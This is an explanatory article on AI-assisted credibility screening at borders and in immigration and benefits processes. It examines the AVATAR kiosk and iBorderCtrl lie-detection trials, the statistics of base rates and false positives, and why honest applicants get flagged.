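# AI interviewers in immigration, benefits and border screening and how they handle suspected falsehoods

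## What automated screening interviews do and what counts as a falsehood

Governments interview people before admitting them at a border, granting them a visa or asylum, or paying them a benefit. The interviewer collects facts and judges whether the applicant is telling the truth. Over the past fifteen years or so, several governments and their contractors have tried to automate part of this work. Some programs ask the questions themselves, others process what an applicant has told a human officer, and the simplest only answer enquiries or accept forms.

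Credibility assessment is the judgement of whether to believe an applicant's account. In asylum cases, where few people can bring documents, it often decides the claim. Software contributes to that judgement by flagging answers or cases for attention. How much weight a flag deserves depends on the many innocent reasons an answer can look wrong and on how rare liars are among the people screened.

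### Three kinds of system

An automated interviewer asks an applicant questions and records the answers, by kiosk, phone, chat or recorded video. The best-known example is the AVATAR kiosk, which questioned travellers in a trial at the Arizona border. In Europe, such systems have stayed experimental. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the automated systems at EU borders and found face-recognition gates, risk scoring and surveillance tools in service, but lie detectors and emotion detectors only in pilots. One pilot was iBorderCtrl, a virtual border guard that the EU helped to fund. Hiring may now be ahead of migration in adopting AI interviews. *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (Jacobs, 2026) reported in September that the US government was about to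 use AI in interviews for some of its own job applicants.

A second group of programs processes interviews that a human officer leads. Britain's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, for example, summarises the transcript of an asylum interview for the caseworker, the official who decides the application or prepares the decision. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, rolled out the tool in April 2026 and a companion tool for searching asylum policy in July 2025. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, 2026), the ministry uses both tools in every asylum decision.

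Chatbots that answer questions or collect forms make up the rest. The standard example is Emma, the virtual assistant of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles applications for visas, work permits, asylum and citizenship. USCIS launched Emma in December 2015 to answer questions in plain English and direct people to the right web page (USCIS, 2015). A Spanish version followed, and *Emma* (2016), a post on the government site Digital.gov, stated that the assistant was software and not a live agent. By August 2024, users whose questions Emma could not answer could reach a member of staff on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. (Nepyork, *USCIS encourages use of existing live chat feature with virtual assistant Emma*, 2024). It is unclear whether Emma still runs in that form in late 2026. This hand-off is a mild case of escalation, which in a screening interview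 means passing the interview or the case from the software to a human officer.

The chatbot Emma does not judge anyone's honesty, but *Who is Emma?*, a university review of its first ten years, lists concerns about the storage of personal information and how the agency could use it. If an agency ever matched chat logs against applications, a casual question about someone's status could seem to contradict what an application says.

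The US plan of June 2026 belongs mostly with the form-collecting tools. Rev's transcript *House DHS Hearing* records Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, answering a congressman who had put the USCIS backlog at 7.23 million cases. Mullin described an automated system, due within 30 days, for the backlog in DACA, the programme that shields from deportation people who came to the country as children. He said staff could not go through the cases one by one. He also wanted a mobile app and an online form that applicants cannot submit until it is complete. IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026) presented this as an AI-driven overhaul, but in the exchange Mullin spoke of "automated" systems, and nothing he described would interview anybody. Applicants were still waiting in October, when CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs*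 (2026) put the median wait for a DACA renewal at seven months.

No government is known to let AI conduct an asylum interview alone. A British government spokesperson said that caseworkers make the decisions and that its AI tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Other governments' silence is weaker evidence that they don't use AI this way, because disclosure can lag behind use. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had run a real-time translation tool since June 2025. A policy analyst who described the tool as used in immigration interviews noted that the public inventory took a year to list it as live.

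Some asylum applicants in the United States now get no interview, because a July 2026 rule allows asylum officers to send them to immigration court based on the written application. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that opposes the rule, points out that officers previously had to draw out all the relevant information in a non-adversarial interview. Without that interview, an applicant whose form contains an odd date loses the first chance to explain it.

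### How an honest answer can look false

An inconsistency is a mismatch between two statements, or between a statement and a record, whatever its cause. For example, an applicant might give one date on a form and another in the interview. Misrepresentation is a deliberate false statement about something that matters to the decision. To accuse the applicant of misrepresentation, an official has to establish that the statement was false, that the applicant knew it was false, and that it mattered to the decision. The mismatch alone is not enough to establish any of these, since sometimes both dates are right.

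An applicant's answers can look false even when the applicant is truthful. On a poor phone line, a speech recogniser may write "fifty" when the caller said "fifteen". Questions can also be ambiguous. A woman who fled her village in March, hid in a border town and crossed the border in May could truthfully answer "When did you leave your country?" with either month. A man with a religious marriage but no civil registration may tick "single" on one form and "married" on the next, and mean the same thing both times.

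Translation adds errors that neither the applicant nor the officer can notice. An interpreter may translate the word for "cousin" as "brother". The Ethiopian calendar runs seven to eight years behind the Western one, so an unconverted birth date makes the applicant appear to be lying about their age. Machine translation, such as the ICE tool, does not remove the risk of such errors, which also exists in written accounts. In a December 2024 congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) asked how the USCIS program for analysing asylum texts dealt with bias against narratives by non-native English speakers.

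Honest people misremember dates and the order of events, and research on asylum applicants and others shows that truthful accounts commonly change between tellings.

When a person's answer conflicts with an official record, the record may be wrong. An old address or a misspelt name can stay in a database for years. *Letter to USCIS raising concerns about its Congressional inquiry process* (Office of Rep. Castor, 2026) describes a case in which USCIS gave a congressional office contradictory dates for a constituent's work permit. USCIS said it had finished producing the permit on 27 July 2026, but in the same reply cited postal records showing delivery to the mailbox on 30 June. A program that treated the postal records as true would have flagged the constituent for denying that the card arrived in June, even though by USCIS's own account the card was not finished until about four weeks later.

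Omissions are the most awkward of these causes because the same gap can be innocent or deliberate. People leave things out because nobody asked, because they did not see the relevance, or because the subject is painful. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, made the last point in 2024 about a pilot in which AI played a refugee so that officers could practise interviewing. In remarks carried by ThePrint, he said that refugees are reluctant to describe their trauma, so the department was training the AI to be reticent too. An applicant who hides a criminal conviction also leaves something out, but that may well be misrepresentation.

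Pérez (2026) explains in *New USCIS Rule* that since 5 August 2026 USCIS officers have been free to refuse an application that lacks required evidence without first asking for it. Mullin's form, which blocks incomplete filing, might prevent some of these refusals. It might also push people to guess at a date they do not remember, which could lead to an inconsistency later.

Of these causes, only the memory error involves the applicant saying something untrue, and even then without intent. A liar can also give any of these innocent explanations, for example by blaming the interpreter, which makes them hard for officials to judge. Officials can check some explanations by using an audio recording to establish what the person said and a second interpreter to establish what it meant, but they have no similar way to check a claim of faded memory.

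### Reading behaviour and comparing content

Screening software flags a suspected falsehood in one of two ways. It can analyse a person's face, eyes or voice and treat certain signals as signs of deceit, or it can compare a statement with another statement or a record.

Detecting lies from behaviour assumes that everyone shows the same non-verbal cues when lying, regardless of ethnicity, age, gender or neurodiversity. Yang and colleagues doubt this. They quote a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, which concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Deceit is even harder to infer because it is not an emotion and has no expression of its own. Nervousness is a poor sign of deceit because most people at a border or in an asylum interview have a lot to lose, and may be nervous even when telling the truth.

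The case for comparing the content of applicants' statements is stronger than the case for reading their behaviour. USCIS has a tool that compares the wording of humanitarian applications with one another and flags possible fraud, according to Alma's *What employers should know about USCIS's use of artificial intelligence*, a company's guide to the department's AI inventory. Shared wording is evidence of a bought story, but two honest people who went to the same translator or legal clinic would also be likely to share wording. The comparison also inherits any transcription errors and outdated records of the kind described above. Still, an officer can put the two passages side by side and ask the applicant about them, whereas a traveller flagged by a machine for an eyelid movement has nothing specific to reply to.

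### How well people do

Any claim about how well a machine detects lies should be compared with how well people do. The usual human figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covered 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

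*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (2011), a later review, describes the common design of the experiments behind the figure. Participants, typically college students, make true or deliberately false statements about their opinions or about events they have witnessed, and other participants watch the videotapes and judge who is lying. Bond and DePaulo counted only studies in which the judges did not know the speakers and had no training from the experimenters and no systematic aids such as a polygraph. Judges had to decide in real time after a brief encounter, and usually half of the statements were lies.

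The 54% figure is a fair measure of how well people can tell whether a stranger is lying after watching and listening for a short while, which is also the task of a behaviour-reading kiosk. It doesn't estimate how often caseworkers are right, because a caseworker in an asylum interview has hours instead of minutes, can ask follow-up questions and has a file to check the answers against. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, accuracy differs little from one setting to another, and individuals barely differ in their skill.

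Bond and DePaulo also found that judges were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see, which supports paying attention to words. They found too that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. The proposed explanation is that observers expect liars to look tormented and anxious, and a truthful person with a great deal at stake can look that way too. Truthful asylum seekers may be misjudged for this reason, since few people have more at stake.

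### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe a test for lying. Sensitivity is the share of liars that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people that it flags. The base rate is the share of the people screened who are in fact lying. Positive predictive value, the one that matters most to a person under suspicion, is the share of flagged people who are in fact lying. It follows from the other three:

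Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 (2%) are lying. Its test correctly classifies 80% of liars and 80% of truthful people, so its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. The test flags 16 of the 20 liars and 196 of the 980 truthful people. Of the 212 people flagged, 16 are lying, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%.

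A person the test flags has a 7.5% chance of lying, up from 2% before the test, and only four of the 788 people it lets through are liars. A flag might justify a second look at a file, but it could hardly justify an adverse decision, meaning a refusal, a cut in benefits or a finding of fraud.

The base rate does most of the work here, as the same test shows when the number of liars changes:

| Liars among 1,000 people | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Positive predictive value |
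|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The bottom row of the table shows laboratory conditions, where half the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the Bond and DePaulo data, discusses the implications of the widespread use of this even split. The table shows that, in screening, a test with respectable experimental results can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if most people are honest. If 2% of people are lying, a test must be right about 98% of liars and 98% of honest people for half of its flags to be correct.

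Human judges do worse by the same calculation. If officers flagged people at the rates in the meta-analysis, 47% of liars and 39% of truthful people, they would flag about 9 of the 20 liars and some 382 honest applicants. The positive predictive value would be 2.4%, barely better than choosing names at random. Real officers might well flag fewer people if they expected fewer lies, so the figure is only an illustration. The base rate is also the number agencies are least likely to know, because successful lies go unrecorded. Without it, a caseworker cannot use an accuracy figure from a trial to judge how far to trust a flag.

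## The AVATAR kiosk at the Arizona border

AVATAR, short for Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time, is a kiosk with an animated face that interviews travellers and analyses how they answer. Researchers at the University of Arizona built it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. In December 2011 they installed one at Nogales, on the Mexican border, and in two tests it questioned 258 people who had applied to join a trusted traveller scheme. The team's own paper, *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, gives the fullest account, including the results and observers' often unflattering notes on the interviews.

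### One interview at Nogales

The scheme, called SENTRI, gives pre-approved, low-risk travellers a fast lane across the border. Applicants fill in an online form, pass checks against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases, and then see an officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), who asks 20 standard questions. Few fail the interview, because CBP has already verified what they wrote. Each interview takes about 20 minutes, and CBP had more applications than its staff could handle. The researchers hoped one officer could eventually oversee four to eight kiosks.

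An applicant who agreed to take part went into an officer's private room and pressed a red button on the kiosk. A man's face appeared on the screen, introduced himself as AVATAR and asked for the applicant's name. He then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had ever used another name, had lived at the same address for five years or had ever taken illegal drugs. Some answers led to a follow-up question. The speech recogniser listened only for "yes", "no" and "repeat". For the second test, the team added Spanish, which 47% of applicants chose. They also dressed the animated officer in a shirt and tie because some officials had wanted him to look more professional.

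The software meanwhile measured the applicant's voice. The kiosk also had an eye tracker, but the team had six weeks to prepare and relied on the voice alone. Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* lists the vocal features as rate, volume, pitch and intonation. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told the magazine that an inflection may indicate uncertainty and a pause might mean the speaker was making up an answer. The software could also flag what a person said, such as admitting a criminal record.

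The kiosk compared each answer with a baseline of the person's normal voice and flagged only large departures from it, so someone who was nervous throughout should not have been flagged for it. Elkins explained in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Tests a Lie Detector-Type Machine for Interrogations on the Mexican Border* (2012) that the statistical model reflects a person's condition when the interview begins. John Kircher, a psychophysiologist at the University of Utah, thought a kiosk more promising than sensors that scan passers-by, since it asks everyone the same questions in the same way. But he doubted the baseline, and said people would need ten minutes or more away from noise, light and strangers before the signals were clean. Elkins thought less controlled settings could work, but conceded that calibrating the system in a busy airport was still a research problem. He said this was why the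 team had begun with trusted travellers, who were under little pressure.

This kind of baseline can correct for constant nervousness but not for a jump in nervousness at one question. A border agency's question about illegal drugs can unsettle even people who have never had anything to do with them.

After the interview, the officer's tablet showed a colour for each answer. In the first test, green meant the voice was normal, orange meant one vocal measure was abnormal, and red meant more than one was. The second test used green, yellow and red. All applicants then spoke to an officer, who could ask about the coloured answers or ignore them. Elkins said the team told officers that "nowhere is deception ever indicated", but the colours stood for low, medium and high risk, and the system's full name refers to truth assessment.

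### How many answers the kiosk flagged

Scientific American reported that the researchers hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second test. They got 124, because the enrolment centre had no room to spare and the kiosk had to share a working office. The results of the two tests were similar:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 134 | 124 |
| Answers rated green | 66% | 61% |
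| Answers rated orange or yellow | 31% | 35% |
| Answers rated red | 3% | 4% |
| *Calculated for an interview of 15 questions:* | | |
| Average number of flags | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Chance of no flag at all | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Chance of at least one red | 37% | 46% |

The average number of flags follows directly from the rates, but the two chances below it assume that each answer is equally likely to be flagged, regardless of the other answers. On that assumption, if the software flags 34% of answers, the chance that all 15 come out green is 0.66 to the 15th power, or about 0.2%, so about two applicants in a thousand would get through without a flag.

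The assumption that flags are independent is probably wrong. One observer noted an interview in which the software marked 16 of 21 answers as suspicious. If flags were independent, only about one interview in 1,700 would have at least that many at the second test's rate. If flags cluster in some interviews, more of the others will have none. At the extreme, if a third of the applicants received every flag, the other two thirds would have none. The team published no counts per person, so the true share of applicants without flags is unknown, but an average of five or six flags per 15 answers is a lot for an officer to follow up.

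The number of applicants who lied is also unknown. All the applicants had passed a background check, and officers seldom rejected anyone at interview, so most of the roughly 1,300 flagged answers were probably true.

Nunamaker and colleagues found no statistical difference in the colours given to American and Mexican citizens in either test, or between English and Spanish interviews in the second. They concluded that the scoring had no cultural bias, but the data do not establish this. Groups could be flagged at similar rates even if one was wrongly flagged more often, and nobody could check which flags were wrong. The first test also included only 22 people who told the kiosk they were Mexican citizens, and many applicants could not use it because they spoke only Spanish.

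### Misheard answers and unread flags

The speech recogniser caused some of the trouble. Observers of the first test saw many cases in which the kiosk registered "yes" as "no", or the reverse. It sometimes mistook background noise, or a remark such as "That's a good question", for an answer. One woman realised she should have answered differently but found no way to go back. A man relying on someone to translate kept answering "sí", which the English-only version did not recognise. Recognition improved in the second test, but the kiosk asked one woman to repeat herself nearly a dozen times, and her interview ended early.

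These errors could have had consequences in the first version, which followed CBP's own practice of ending the interview after a disqualifying answer, such as an admission of false information on the application. If the kiosk registered an applicant's "no" as "yes", the interview could have ended with no opportunity to explain. The second version asked every question regardless of the answers. The researchers made this change because officers often needed the information from the remaining questions, but it was also a better way to treat a suspected falsehood, since a single answer no longer ended the interview.

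Other answers were at risk because the questions were unclear. Women who had changed their surname on marriage did not know whether they had "used other names". A Mexican citizen stopped to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country. Another applicant often crossed at Mariposa and was unsure whether she normally entered through Nogales. The officer present said Mariposa is part of the Nogales port, so the right answer was "yes". A human interviewer can quickly clear up such doubts, but the kiosk accepted no explanations, and hesitation could also make a voice look abnormal. When a woman quietly helped her husband with his English, his answers showed up as slow.

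The flags then went to officers who had received no formal training in reading them. Some did not know the tablet application existed. One did not know there were different reasons for a flag, and another thought "voice quality", one of the measures on the screen, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Officers who had learned to look for other signs of deceit sometimes ignored the voice analysis. Reviewing the flags was also tedious, because a single interview could require a dozen clicks. Some officers interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, which doubled the work the kiosk was supposed to reduce.

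Nunamaker and colleagues state that AVATAR had no part in accepting or refusing any application, so ignoring its flags did no harm. For the same reason, the trial could not show how officers would behave if they understood the colours and their managers expected them to act on the flags.

### What the accuracy figures measured

Neither test at Nogales measured accuracy, which would have required the team to find out which answers were false. The team left the performance of the risk scoring to later studies. The accuracy figures cited for the kiosk come from laboratory work and staged exercises.

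The best documented figure is 94%. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, tested the kiosk on 37 border guards from European countries and two officers from the United States and Canada. To play imposters, they picked the four guards who were most confident that they could lie undetected. Each imposter received a visa with a false date of birth and was told the day before to note the error. The four also met in secret to plan a pretend bomb attack. Everyone else carried a correct visa and was told to behave normally. The kiosk asked each person a few simple questions, displayed the visa for 15 seconds and asked whether the details were right.

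Two of the eight measures separated the groups. The imposters' voice quality, a ratio of clear tone to noise in the voice, fell further in the course of the interview, and they looked at the date of birth for about twice as long. Pitch and pupil size showed no difference. From the two useful measures an algorithm derived a decision rule that caught all four imposters and wrongly accused two honest participants. The paper gives the overall accuracy as 94.47%. (Its statistics cover 38 people, and two errors in 38 would be 94.74%, so the digits may have been swapped.)

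This is weak evidence that the kiosk can detect lies. A rule that called all 38 people honest would have been 89% accurate. The researchers' rule caught all four imposters, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 40%. The real uncertainty is greater, because they fitted the rule to the same people they scored it on and report no separate test group. The eye measure looks especially fragile, because viewing times varied so widely among the four imposters that one or two of them may account for most of the difference.

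The eye measure also worked because the researchers knew where the lie was. At a real border, nobody knows in advance which detail on a visa is false, and an honest traveller with a misprinted birth date would probably stare at it too. When Elkins and colleagues left out the eye measure and used voice alone, as the kiosk at Nogales did, they got many more false positives.

The study may also explain why the Nogales kiosk flagged so much. The voice quality of honest participants fell during the interview too, which the researchers attributed to stress after a harmless opening question. If the Nogales baseline came from the opening moments, as Elkins's description suggests, an honest person's later answers could differ enough from it to trigger flags.

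The 84% and 93% figures are much harder to trace. They appear in The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's student newspaper, which attributed them to the "latest study" by Doug Derrick, then the project's lead researcher. He said the kiosk's sensors were right 84% of the time, and 93% when combined with the voice, in tests on students and EU border guards. The article names no paper and gives no sample size. No known published study reports either figure.

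The 84% may come from an eye-tracking experiment in the team's patent application, *Embedded Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing* (2013), though the link is a guess. Only some participants assembled a mock bomb, but all of them later looked at a picture of it with the switch and battery removed. Those who had built it looked longer at the altered area, and their pupils widened more. The rule classed a person as unfamiliar with the bomb if they spent less than 23% of the time looking at that area and their pupils changed by less than 0.28 millimetres. This tests recognition, so the interviewer must already know what a guilty person would recognise. Most questions at Nogales, such as those about old addresses, don't provide a comparable item to test.

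The same application claims a rule for detecting lies by voice, which treats an answer as potentially untruthful if the pitch is above the speaker's average and the ratio of tone to noise rises. In the imposter study, that ratio fell among the liars, and pitch made no difference. *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, a study of commercial products, notes that earlier investigations had found such software no better than chance at detecting deception, but they had tested only the software's verdicts and not the underlying measurements.

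In Security Today's *Facial Lie Detection Tech Being Developed for Airports, Border Crossings* (2011), Derrick put laboratory accuracy at about 89%, and Government Technology quoted him as saying it had reached 90%. Security Today also described an exercise in Warsaw in which half of a group of EU border guards packed mock bombs and tried to get past the kiosk. The kiosk detected all the bombers, with "some" false positives. Readers cannot judge this result without the number of false positives, because a kiosk that flagged everyone would also detect every bomber.

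Elkins later gave a lower estimate, which Hot Air's *The future of border security* (2018) reports as 60 to 75%, and sometimes up to 80%. That would still be better than unaided human judges, but where few travellers lie, most of those flagged would be telling the truth.

### Bucharest, Ottawa and the company

The team next took the kiosk to Europe. Nunamaker (2014), in *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport*, announced a test sponsored by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The kiosk interviewed arriving travellers in their own languages and sent summaries to border guards' tablets. Nunamaker wrote that the results would shape future use but did not report any.

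Canada's border agency was helping to test AVATAR by January 2017 (Norman, 2017, *Lie detector technology tested by customs in Canada*). San Diego State University, where Elkins had become a professor, described the Canadian work in *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018). At an airport in Ottawa, 82 volunteers answered 17 questions in a mock customs interview, and half of the volunteers carried a package of pretend drugs. Icons in the corners of the screen showed guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs. Eye tracking worked best, because the mock smugglers tended to avoid looking at the drugs icon. The article gives no accuracy figure.

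In the earlier study, liars looked longer at the false date, but in Ottawa they looked away from the guilty picture. Elkins explains the difference by saying that different situations call for different measures, and that there is "no Pinocchio's nose". That may well be right, but it means that success in one staged scenario is weak evidence of success in the next. An agency would have to validate the kiosk separately for each set of questions, on people whose honesty it could establish by other means.

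In 2018 the University of Arizona licensed AVATAR to Discern Science International, a start-up with Jay Nunamaker, the project's leader, as president and chief executive. Tumarkin (2018), in *UA Licenses Deception-Detecting AVATAR to Startup*, an article from the university's licensing office, put the accuracy at 70 to 92% "depending on the application" but did not name the studies behind that figure. Nunamaker said the system had to let innocent people through and pick out deceivers in about 30 seconds. He also planned to pay people well if they could fool it, a harder test than asking volunteers to lie.

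Supporters argued that false positives matter little when a human makes the final check. Igor Baikalov, chief scientist at the security firm Securonix, made this argument in a report by Verdict, adding that the kiosk would reduce guards' workload and let them concentrate on truly suspicious people. The kiosk would reduce their workload only if it cleared most travellers. At the rates seen in Nogales, nearly every interview could leave something for an officer to ask about. Even if officers looked only at red answers, those might turn up in more than a third of interviews.

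Early on, the kiosk's developers, Nunamaker and colleagues, listed visa decisions and applications for citizenship, asylum and refugee status as possible uses. HSToday, a security news site, later suggested using it for the initial screening of asylum seekers at busy crossings. The published tests do not support using it for asylum screening. The Nogales applicants were low-risk volunteers answering yes or no, whereas an asylum seeker has to give a long account of events that may be painful to describe, so a change of voice would be unsurprising.

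According to SDSU's April 2018 article, AVATAR was not yet in official use. No border agency is known to have adopted it since, and it is unclear whether Discern Science still offers it in late 2026. Google's patent database lists the application as abandoned.

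## iBorderCtrl, the European Union's virtual border guard

iBorderCtrl moved the automated interview from a kiosk at the border to the traveller's own computer. The name is short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019 and held pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The EU paid the whole cost of about €4.5 million. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by a group that investigates automated decisions, lists 13 partners, including the Hungarian police, the Latvian border guard and Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers built the lie detector. They published a result for each person in their main test, so outsiders can estimate what the detector would do at a real border.

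### From the webcam to the border post

At home, travellers uploaded their travel documents to a website, then answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed their faces. The site gave them a QR code. At the border, a human guard scanned the code with a handheld device, took fingerprints and compared the traveller's face with the passport. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, published in July 2019, the device also showed a score out of 100 for the traveller's honesty.

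Another program combined the lie detector's result with the document and biometric checks and sorted travellers by risk. In the plan that AlgorithmWatch quotes, low-risk travellers would have their details quickly re-checked at the border, and higher-risk travellers would be checked more thoroughly.

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* that the final avatar would change its attitude from question to question according to the deception score. Another project publication describes it acting "rather sceptical" when an answer seems wrong. If the software misread an honest traveller's face, the avatar would be colder at the next question, and the traveller might well tense up in ways that raised the score again. O'Shea and colleagues describe no step where the avatar tells the traveller which answer looked false or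 asks for an explanation.

### How the detector scored an answer

The detector was a version of Silent Talker, a patented system from the same university. It analysed only how people's faces and heads moved, not what they said. The software cut the video into one-second segments of 30 frames. A first set of neural networks located the face and eyes, and a second set recorded their state, such as whether the left eye was open, half closed or closed. The software summarised each second as 38 numbers describing the eyes, the face and the angle of the head. A final network turned these into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

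The score for a question was the average over all the usable seconds of the answer:

Question score = (sum of the scores for each second) ÷ (number of usable seconds)

The software classified an answer as truthful if it scored −0.05 or below, deceptive if it scored +0.05 or above, and unknown if it fell in between. The unknown band covered only a twentieth of the scale, so a score slightly above or below zero was enough for a verdict. For example, if the network scored six seconds of a ten-second answer at +0.3 and the other four at −0.3, the average was +0.06 and the software classified the answer as deceptive.

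The designers accepted the psychologists' objection that no single movement reveals a lie, so they trained a network on examples to detect combinations of movements associated with lying. As a result, a guard could not tell a traveller what had looked suspicious.

Researchers disagree about whether such combinations exist at all. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that fleeting facial expressions can reveal an intention to deceive. Other psychologists think these expressions may reveal suppressed emotion rather than deceit. O'Shea and colleagues distinguish their "microgestures" from Ekman's expressions and say they need no theory of why a movement occurs. Minkin and Brandner concede that a disputed theory might not matter if the detector were accurate enough, which makes the tests of its accuracy important.

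### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

O'Shea and colleagues tested the detector on 32 volunteers (their abstract says 30), none of whom had a real trip that depended on the result. Fifteen told the truth, using their own names, speaking about a real friend or relative and packing a suitcase with ordinary holiday things. The other 17 had a false identity, an invented relative and a suitcase in which an accomplice of the researchers had hidden a prohibited item in a perfume box. Depending on the group, the item was a supposed biohazard in a test tube, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a forbidden agricultural product such as seeds. Everyone answered the same 13 questions about who they were, who could vouch for them and what was in the case. The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher decided when to play each question.

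In this experiment's most impressive result, the network classified between 93.6% and 96.8% of the test samples correctly, depending on its size. The researchers trained it on 70% of their 86,586 one-second video samples, used 20% to check it during training and tested it on the remaining 10%.

But samples from the same person were in both the training and the test data. Each volunteer contributed about 2,700 samples, which would be 45 minutes of video if they did not overlap. The interviews were almost certainly shorter, so many samples probably shared most of their frames with others. Each volunteer also played the same role throughout. A network could therefore do very well by recognising people. Once it had learned to label a certain man as a liar, it could label his remaining samples correctly without detecting any signs of lying. At a border it would have no earlier labelled footage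 of the traveller, so the 95% does not measure how well it would do with strangers. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that this method builds in some characteristics of the people it is supposed to classify.

They also ran a fairer test. They held back one truthful volunteer and one liar, trained the network on the other 30 people, and then tried it on the two it had never seen. They did this nine times, with these results:

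| Test | Truthful volunteer | Correct | Lying volunteer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |
| Average | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

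The truth-tellers had the higher average. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) swaps the two averages in one passage, although its tables have them right. The paper does not explain what the percentages count. They are most likely shares of each person's answers, because values such as 10%, 50% and 90% fit about a dozen answers each.

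With nine people in each group, the averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 94% for the truth-tellers and about 47% to 100% for the liars, so the result for liars is compatible with guessing. The researchers also set the cut-off points by hand using data from the same experiment, which may have made the results look better than they would on new data. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that 30 people are too few to train a network on 38 features, because the network can easily learn patterns that hold only for those 30.

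The mix of men and women is another problem. Seven of the ten women in the experiment lied, compared with ten of the 22 men, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that gender was one of the 38 features. A network could gain accuracy by leaning towards calling women liars. The table is consistent with this, though far too small to prove it. The only truthful woman there had the worst result of all the truth-tellers, and the detector did much better on lying women (87% on average) than on lying men (57%). O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance in gender and ethnicity and expected a larger, more varied group to improve accuracy.

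### What the error rates mean at a border

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik took the two averages at face value and calculated what would happen in mass screening. They treated 73.66% as the sensitivity. The false positive rate is then 100% − 75.55% = 24.45%. If 1,000 travellers take the interview and 5% of them lie, there are 50 liars and 950 honest people:

- Liars flagged: 0.7366 × 50 = 36.8
- Liars missed: 0.2634 × 50 = 13.2
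- Honest travellers flagged: 0.2445 × 950 = 232.3
- Honest travellers cleared: 0.7555 × 950 = 717.7

Positive predictive value = 36.8 ÷ (36.8 + 232.3) = 13.7%

About 37 flags would be right and 232 wrong. The paper's text says about 38 liars would be caught, but its table gives 36.8. If only one traveller in 1,000 lies, the detector would flag 244 honest people and have a 74% chance of catching the one liar, so about 0.3% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, about one traveller in four would have to be lying.

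If the detector worked as well as reported and 5% of travellers lied, guards who searched the 269 flagged travellers would find about 37 liars, compared with about 13 if they searched 269 travellers at random. The flags would therefore help guards choose whose bags to search, but they would still be a poor reason to disbelieve any particular traveller.

The Intercept's reporter tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered every question honestly, but the software classified four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her the system suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. The project did not usually give travellers their results, and The Intercept obtained hers only by filing a request under European data protection law.

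If the detector wrongly flags 24.45% of truthful answers, as in the validation study, an honest person who answers 16 questions will get 3.9 false flags on average. She got four, which is close to that average, but a single case cannot establish an error rate.

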